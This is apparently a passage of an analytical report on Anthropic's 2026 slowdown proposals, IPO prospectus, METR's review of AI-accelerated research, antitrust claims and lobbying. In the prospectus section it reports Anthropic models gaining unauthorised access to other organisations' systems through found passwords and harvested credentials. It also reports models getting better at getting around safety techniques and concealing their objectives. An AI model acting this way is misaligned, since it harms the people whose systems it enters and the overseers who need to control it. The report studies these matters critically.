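This period runs from March to September 2027. The warning is about what could happen, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. It goes well beyond anything outsiders have tested, since the simulated networks that AISI used for Mythos Preview had no defenders. But the incidents behind it are well documented. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists hacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which the companies disclosed between July and September. Disclosing them was risky. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world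 attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko said that companies trying to use such incidents for fundraising "are playing with fire", and pointed out that victims could file criminal complaints.

The September plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to do this immediately and wanted governments to require it of the other labs. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with legal help from governments. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

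Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous one might behave, so nobody would have known how to use the time. He believes that an extra year or two now, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His case depends on this belief as much as on his forecasts, because a delay achieves little if safety research makes no progress during it.

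The November essay was more specific about the law he wanted. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. **Risk assessments.** Labs would assess a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
2. **Tests and audits.** Government agencies or licensed evaluators would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
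3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help to build later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei left the levels to a qualified agency.

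Amodei wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. He also supported three bills on chip exports, according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

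### Marketing for the listing

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the listing. Like the Mythos warning in April, the essay suggested that Anthropic's AI was very capable. But promising to develop new models more slowly and asking that the government be able to block them are poor ways to advertise.

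The best evidence against this reading is that eleven days after trading began, with the shares already sold, Amodei asked for stricter rules than he had in September and announced a delay. If all he wanted was a successful listing, he could have kept quiet. He still had an interest in the share price, as did his staff and early investors.

The delay did not seem to worry investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the shares rose 15.9% that day, adding roughly $190 billion to the value of the company's existing stock. Share prices move for many reasons, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* noted that the shares had been below their listing price the week before, but the announcement probably did not cost shareholders much.

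### Sacks's accusation

David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had ruled out a bailout for OpenAI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argued that if the people who run Anthropic and OpenAI think AI is advancing too fast, they can delay training their next models without anyone's permission, and that a law would add only power over everyone else.

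Amodei answers that competitors would not stop. US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic alone stopped for six months, OpenAI would probably release similar models. Anthropic would lose its lead and the public would be hardly any safer. This explains why an honest company might want a law, but not why a company would need one before slowing down a little. Altman had said in September that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law.

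Sacks therefore makes a good point about permission, but it does little to show capture. Congress has not passed Amodei's plan, so he has at most attempted capture, and someone attempting it would be unlikely to exempt small companies, as the plan does. They would also be unlikely to choose the plan's waiting period, which would first bind the lab with the most capable model. By most measures that was Anthropic, and 60 to 90 days is a large part of a lead of a few months.

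On the other hand, if every lab had to wait the same amount of time, the leaders would stay ahead. The rules would also start to apply to a new company just as it became a serious competitor.

A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress is better evidence for Sacks. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had campaigned for California's SB 53, said the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged the draft stronger than an existing bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

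The draft conflicts with his public requests that federal law be a floor and that the government have real power to block models. The November essay came after the leak, so he may have changed his mind or given in to criticism. Either way, legislators should compare the essay with the next text that Anthropic's lobbyists support.

### The cartel argument and the antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

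This accusation makes economic sense. New models are expensive, and a lab has to keep training them mainly because its competitors do. OpenAI lost more in the third quarter of 2026 than it took in. If all the labs agreed to train new models less often, each could sell its existing ones for longer, and customers would wait longer for better ones. The export controls that Amodei wants would help by holding back Chinese companies that might otherwise take those customers. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* similarly accused him of using regulation to preserve an American monopoly.

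A slowdown would be riskier for Anthropic than this suggests, because the company needs fast growth to pay for its computing contracts. Amodei was also asking for export controls in March 2025, long before he wanted a slowdown.

The legal case also has to show an agreement, because American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade but does not prohibit companies from independently doing the same thing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's whole reply to the essay was "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry should pace development and promised to admit evaluators too. A public invitation followed by acceptances looks more like an agreement than imitation alone does, but neither man agreed to a date, a price or a limit on training.

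Amodei had recognised the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better, since it could allow competitors to share safety tests without letting them agree on how fast to improve their products.

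### Critics who want more

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects from the opposite side that the industry cannot restrain itself. Events since September mostly support him. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that Anthropic had kept updating its best models after calling for a slowdown. The 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also dropped the company's earlier commitment to stop if it could not show that a model was safe enough. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new document a plan of action, "not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time.

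Amodei largely agrees with Karpf, and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Karpf's objection is therefore an argument against the voluntary parts of the plan and for the proposed law, while Sacks's is an argument against the law.

Several critics outside the AI industry want a stricter law than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quoted Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed banning AI "too powerful for humans to control". The blogger thezvi supports Amodei's positions on state law and liability but doubts that the risk assessments would work, because a lab could satisfy the law with one that revealed little.

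In Yandle's terms, the Baptists want a ban, while the suspected bootlegger is asking for milder restrictions. This makes it less likely that Amodei invented the danger to benefit his company. He could still have a commercial motive, because a company that fears a ban has good reason to propose a milder law. But he called for a power to block models in June, and Sanders and Casar did not introduce their bill until September.

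### What Anthropic gave up

The November essay came with a list of things Anthropic was already doing. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* gives the number of evaluators.

| What Anthropic gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|
| At least six weeks before the initial training of its next model, which moves from November to January | Sales of its existing models |
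| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days | The rest of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to require |
| General release of new frontier models, for now | The freedom to resume when it chooses |
| The time of dozens of technical staff, who moved to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow | Its computing contracts |
| Some secrecy, by giving six METR researchers access like an employee's since mid-October | Control over some confidential information |

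Amodei described these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He said the training delay was not a response to any incident and would last longer if he was unsatisfied in January.

Losing six weeks matters when competitors are a few months behind, but it slows development only slightly. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. If the company made no progress for six weeks of every year, that figure would fall to about 1.7. Anthropic also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which a company with valuable secrets should want to do anyway.

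The 14-day wait is harder to judge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or about one every four to six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait would take up a third to a half of the time each model is the newest. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, researchers would always work with a model at least one generation old. But the legal limit would apply only to a "much more capable" model, so a lab that improved its models in small steps might never trigger it.

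Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay, because Anthropic had not announced a November start. The embedded evaluators could confirm it, but according to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

Calvin had listed actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's message, including its new chip design team, its heavy spending on automating AI research and the change to its scaling policy. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made. It had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and he said it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Its filters against biological weapons block so many harmless questions that competitors mention this when selling their own products. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

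These sacrifices are good evidence that Amodei believes the dangers are real. Calvin's list strongly suggests that the company will not give up its place at the frontier because of them, and Amodei does not really deny this. He argues that other labs copy Anthropic's safety practices more readily when it leads. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators supports this claim, but a company that wanted to lead for the money would make the same argument.

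### How independent is METR?

METR has produced the best outside evidence on Anthropic's speed, and its researchers are now also embedded at the company as evaluators. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR, which does not accept payment for its evaluations. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to models and tokens. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it would be worse off if a lab withdrew them.

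METR also has personal ties to the labs. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Until 2023, METR was part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold the company to its mission.

Such ties could make METR too gentle with Anthropic. They could also make it too alarmed, because many people in this circle expect AI to be dangerous, and evaluators matter more if it is. METR's record gives some evidence against both biases. Its 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, a result that was unwelcome to the labs and gave little cause for alarm. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.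 Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff, and METR knew from earlier research that people's answers to such surveys are unreliable.

METR published a harsher review on 20 October, a month before the listing. Anthropic had claimed in a report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

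An evaluator under Anthropic's control would not have published that while the company was seeking investors. The evaluator also agreed that the risk was low, which it would not have done if it were determined to frighten people.

The more serious limit on METR's independence is Anthropic's right to remove confidential information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the November report on its speed. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had been free to reach its own conclusions. He defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers have to trust METR's reading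 of evidence they cannot see.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic's case for a slowdown depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, and the evidence in its June post came mostly from the company's own records. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company admitted that this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

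METR's study was much more thorough. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier trend, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR estimated that the true speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times.

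It expressed confidence that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but described that number as very uncertain. On this estimate, AI alone would have multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.7.

In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, staff gave a far higher figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, with good reason, since the programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company as a whole could have gained much less. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go only 1.7 times as fast.

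The estimates below measure different things, so only the middle rows are roughly comparable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the figure for Opus 5.5 and the forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. The August figure comes from a forum post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*.

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | Company records |
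| Greenblatt, for 2026 | A speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times | An outsider's forecast |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Less than a doubling of the rate of progress | Company data |
| Anthropic, on Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Company data |
| Anthropic, on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Company data |
| METR, November 2026 | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 to 3 | Company data, including unreleased models |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human researchers, probably in 2027 | Mainly an estimate of the speed-up at one lab |

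METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's own, mostly because it included newer models. This counts against the view that the company was exaggerating. Anthropic also had a reason to understate its speed, because a doubling is one of the thresholds in its scaling policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed that threshold already. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, which makes its result more convincing than if they had predicted it.

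There are still reasons for doubt. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Progress could also exceed the recent pace if automating more of the research speeds it up further. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

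METR did not find recursive self-improvement in the strict sense either. Researchers at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant, and McCandlish said it cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen". In November he was more careful and distinguished AI that helps researchers from AI that builds its successor alone. He thought the second might be possible "in the near future".

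The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published new forecasts on 10 November in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

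This update's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. METR had published such an estimate five days earlier, using Anthropic's data. Amodei's warning, METR's report and the update therefore seem to rest largely on the same internal records. Together they deserve little more weight than METR's report does alone, though a legislator might take them as three separate pieces of evidence.

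According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, but only Anthropic and METR have seen those models at work. Outsiders will be able to repeat the tests when Anthropic sells the models, but its pause on new releases will delay that.

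## What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, six weeks after Dario Amodei asked the labs to slow down. The company had already described its technology to the public in essays and to officials in written submissions. Investors could sue if the prospectus described that technology wrongly, so it is a useful check on whether Anthropic tells everyone the same thing.

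Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, or about 28%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the length of Anthropic's risk factors as 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. The length of the list is a poor measure of the danger, since Quantinuum's is also long and hardly anyone thinks that company could cause human extinction.

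### What the law punishes in each place

A prospectus is part of a registration statement, which a company files with the SEC. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can recover losses if the statement contained a falsehood that would matter to a reasonable investor, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the banks that managed the sale and the executives who signed the statement can also be liable, unless they show that they took reasonable care.

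If Anthropic's shares fell 20% below the listing price because of something the company had concealed, buyers could claim up to $18.7 billion of the $93.5 billion they paid.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a listed company's forward-looking claims, such as forecasts, if the company labels them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the person suing cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour, so companies that go public in the ordinary way usually leave revenue forecasts out of the prospectus. OpenAI, which is still private, could give its investors a figure for 2030, and under the main federal rule against fraud it would be liable only if it misled them knowingly or recklessly.

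Courts treat opinions more leniently than facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that investors would expect to hear. The court's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer.

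Vague optimism is even safer legally, because judges assume that reasonable investors do not rely on it. In their letter to shareholders, Anthropic's founders called the company "a deeply values-driven organization", which would be hard to prove false.

| Where a company speaks | Main rule | What someone would have to prove | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Section 11 of the Securities Act | A material falsehood or omission, but not intent | Buyers' losses |
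| Essay or interview that investors rely on | SEC Rule 10b-5 | That the speaker misled investors knowingly or recklessly and caused a loss | Investors' losses |
| Submission to the executive branch | The federal false statements law | A deliberate falsehood on a material point | Up to five years in prison |
| Testimony to Congress | Perjury law, if under oath; the false statements law, in committee investigations and reviews | A deliberate falsehood on a material point | Up to five years in prison |
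| Any statement about catastrophic risk from a lab's own models | California's SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement that was not both reasonable and in good faith | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalties for lying to Congress hardly affect forecasts, although they look severe. A prediction is a lie only if the speaker does not believe it, and a prosecutor would have to prove that disbelief beyond reasonable doubt. So an executive who tells senators that a rule would be disastrous for the country runs almost no legal risk.

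SB 53 covers what a lab says about catastrophic risk from its own models and about how it manages that risk, wherever the lab says it. The law also forbids large developers to misstate whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only California's attorney general can enforce it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must have one of a few causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

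Amodei's jobs forecasts therefore fall outside SB 53. His September warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet probably does too, because he was describing future agents that could belong to any lab. The ban is much more likely to cover Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low in July. METR found that Anthropic had not supported this claim adequately but agreed with it, so the state would struggle to show that it was false.

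### Why a listed danger is weak evidence of belief

Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Only buyers can sue under Section 11, and they have losses to recover only if the shares fall. Anthropic loses nothing in court by listing a danger that never materialises, but it may owe billions if it leaves out one that does. Courts are also more forgiving of a forecast that comes with specific warnings about what could go wrong.

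The warning in Anthropic's prospectus adds little to Amodei's earlier ones as evidence that the company's managers take the danger seriously, because its lawyers would probably have listed the danger either way. Suppose a company's lawyers would list a danger with probability 0.95 if its managers took it seriously and 0.8 if they did not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the listing would raise a reader's estimate that the managers take the danger seriously from 20% to only 23%. For Anthropic the 0.8 should probably be higher, because Amodei had warned of catastrophe for years and any future plaintiff could have cited those warnings if the prospectus had left the danger out.

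A warning about extinction also gives investors little reason to prefer other shares, because extinction would make those worthless too.

Caution about lawsuits does not fully explain Anthropic's filing. SpaceX also owns a frontier lab and listed under the same law a few months earlier, but Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. The difference came from something besides the law, whether Anthropic's convictions or its past statements.

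Much of the rest could have come from almost any AI company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists warnings that safeguards might be inadequate, that a crisis over Taiwan could interrupt chip supplies, and that cloud companies might favour their own models.

Statements about what has already happened are much better evidence. Federal appeals judges have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for saying that problems might occur when they allegedly already had. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.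 It could face costly lawsuits if either statement were false, so both deserve more weight than the warning about humanity.

### The same subjects for different audiences

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) contain the longest extracts on safety and regulation from the prospectus. The table compares Anthropic's statements to investors with what it or its leaders had told other people.

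| Subject | To the public or officials | To investors | How the prospectus compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Milder |
| Oversight of its models | The risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July | The company's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Starker |
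| Recursive self-improvement | AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer by helping to build its successors | The company may soon meet its own definition of drastic acceleration | Milder |
| Slowing down | Labs should agree on limits to the pace of progress | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures, and success depends on having the best models | Starker about commercial pressure |
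| Regulation | Government should be able to block dangerous models | Rules that Anthropic supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors" | Consistent, but about costs |
| The economy | Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear | Office work is worth over $40 trillion a year, and AI can make workers more productive | Much more cheerful |

#### Catastrophe and oversight

The passage on catastrophe has no number or date. It states only that people have raised concerns, which would be true even if those concerns were baseless, so it leaves open whether the danger is real.

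Anthropic was blunter about its own operations. Nolan quotes its warning that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, much of which its models now help carry out, or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. The company also admitted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It doubted that even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident. A regulator who read only Anthropic's claim that the risk was low would not have learned how much the company worries about whether it can keep measuring that risk.

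#### Recursive self-improvement

Anthropic added its most specific warning a week after the first filing. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in the amended prospectus of 2 November, the company expected it could imminently reach the level of AI-driven acceleration defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations of future models, not current ones.

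That sounds milder than Amodei's September essay, but both can be true. The essay's phrase "drastically faster" has no fixed meaning, while the scaling policy sets its threshold at a doubling, which Anthropic did not think it had reached in August. METR finished collecting its data four days before the amendment. Anthropic may have added the warning because it knew what METR was finding and could have been liable for leaving out something so important.

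Infobae also describes a risk that Anthropic would recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened, because the data it uses to measure progress arrive late. Inc. Russia reports that this had already happened with earlier models, which would be evidence that Anthropic's monitoring had failed, rather than only a reason to improve it.

Anthropic told the public in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. Its co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect to be able to let Claude do this safely without meaningful human oversight, even if it became technically possible.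 These statements are more worrying together than separately, because Clark thinks the ability will probably exist in about two years and Anthropic does not expect to be able to use it safely without that oversight.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the business plan very differently from the risk factors. He concludes that the core of the plan is to "close the loop" of recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to rivals if it does not. The two positions are compatible if AI does most of the research while people stay in charge, but commercial pressure will then push the company to keep reducing how much of the research people do.

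#### Slowing down

Anthropic told investors and the public much the same thing about acting alone. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company supported a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would wait for the whole industry to join before carrying out the rest of Amodei's slowdown.

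After the listing, the company went further and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for anyone. If it had decided this before the listing, the law might have required it to tell investors, depending on how much a six-week delay mattered to them. The shares rose on the news, so buyers had no loss from it to recover.

#### Regulation

In a list of risks, Anthropic told investors that the rules it supports would apply to itself and could limit how it develops and releases models. This is only weak evidence against the accusation that it seeks regulatory capture, because a company would not normally use a list of risks to promote benefits such as an advantage over competitors.

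According to Lansing, the draft bill that Anthropic showed to Congress would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing finds the number startling, but SB 53 uses the same number in its definition of catastrophe. The word "imminent" is more concerning, because an agency would struggle to prove that a model it had only tested was about to kill anyone. The "unacceptable risk" in Amodei's essays is a much lower standard, and the prospectus would not have revealed the difference.

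#### The size of the market

In August, newspapers expected Anthropic to tell investors that its potential revenue exceeded $30 trillion. ChannelNews' *Anthropic Bets Big on AI With $30 Trillion Revenue Opportunity* traces this figure to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the work of the world's "knowledge workers" had been worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, but it did not formally state the size of its market.

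The wording suits the law well. The $40 trillion is an estimate of work that people have already done, so it is not a forecast that could prove wrong. For the future, Anthropic cited the research firm IDC's estimate that AI will have added $22.5 trillion to the world economy by 2031, and wrote only that "we believe the impact could be even greater".

A $40 trillion market also makes the company's valuation look modest, because the $150 billion a year that Anthropic would have to earn to justify it is less than 0.4% of that amount. But AI companies could not collect the full value of office work. If AI did a task for a tenth of what a person charges, only that tenth would be revenue, and competition might reduce it further.

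The number is hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment. Anthropic told investors that its "near-term opportunity" was to make knowledge workers more productive and expand the value of their work. If AI instead replaced half of entry-level office workers, much of the gain would come from paying fewer people. The prospectus does mention disruption, but in far calmer terms than Amodei, calling it "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also mentions a $200 million commitment to study such changes and their effects with governments.

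### Advocacy as a risk to shareholders

Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could make it a political target. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company listed the risks of investigations, rules applied selectively, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff, and wrote that it expected to keep speaking out. Anthropic did not name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel".

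Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company cited three government actions that had already happened: the February order that stopped federal agencies from using its models, the Pentagon's supply chain label and the June export restrictions. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing them would do little direct damage. The export restrictions were more serious because they affected every customer.

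It is less certain that the government was punishing Anthropic for its advocacy, because the Pentagon dispute was about military use of Claude, not a proposed AI law. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August and called the government's actions retaliation for protected speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the supply chain label in September. Amodei also had a private dinner with Trump before a summit of AI executives, so relations are not uniformly hostile.

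Anthropic told investors that its advocacy might cost them money and that it would continue. Giving this warning was less risky for Anthropic than it seems. Mowshowitz notes that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, so new shareholders could not have stopped the advocacy, and the warning makes it harder for them to sue over its effects. The government measures Anthropic has already suffered are stronger evidence that it is willing to accept losses for its positions.

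Anthropic also complained that regulators had used its disclosures to justify scrutinising it more closely than less open competitors. This gives every lab a reason to disclose less, so a lab may publish a calm report because it has learned that openness brings more scrutiny.

### Playing down the danger or advertising it

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He objects that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated misalignment as an ordinary engineering problem, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Companies can be liable under Section 11 for exaggerating their prospects or understating their risks, so legal caution alone should have led Anthropic to make modest claims about its market and strong warnings about catastrophe. Instead, it gave investors a figure for the market but didn't quantify the risk of catastrophe.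 This partly supports Mowshowitz's view, but the frank passages about oversight are evidence against it, and a probability of extinction would have been very hard to justify in a legal document.

Inc. Russia, by contrast, suggests that the frightening statements may partly serve as marketing, though it accepts that Claude's abilities did jump in 2026. Boston 25 News calls the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. The warning about imminent acceleration fits this reading best, since a company whose AI speeds up its own research may outrun its competitors. But Anthropic left this warning out of the version that received the most attention and added it a week later among the risk factors, which counts against the marketing explanation. The passages about alignment that can't be measured and accidents that can't be insured are also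 unlikely to attract many buyers.

David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He considers this a governance problem. His point holds whether the company exaggerated or understated the danger, because selling the shares increased the pressure to keep up.

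*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that the prospectus treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. It even lists the company's candour as a risk, because its public statements "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, maintains a register of 103 AI risks and found some of them missing from the prospectus. The prospectus mentions people relying too much on AI only once, in passing, and does not mention workers losing skills, as a Polish doctor did after relying on an algorithm.

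This describes the document fairly but is a weak criticism of the company, because SEC rules require companies to disclose the risks of buying their shares. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a wider purpose, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. SB 53 also requires published reports on catastrophic risk, but not on lost skills or jobs. A public statement would also need a penalty for omissions. Anthropic gives investors 93 pages of risks largely because it could owe them money for leaving one out, and the public has no similar claim.

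## Political spending in the 2026 US elections

OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than ever on lobbying in Washington in 2026. AI companies, executives and investors spent far more on the midterm elections of 3 November, in which the Democrats made large gains in both houses of Congress.

### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each set a company record for federal lobbying spending between July and September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The table also includes first-half figures from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Google's usual spending from UA.News's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), and older figures from Axios's *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

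| Company | July to September 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Usually over $3 million a quarter | $3 million in the same quarter of 2023 |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $640,000 in all of 2024 |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $5.64 million since January 2026; at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $3.75 million since January 2026 |
| Meta | not given | $5.1 million in the same quarter of 2023 |

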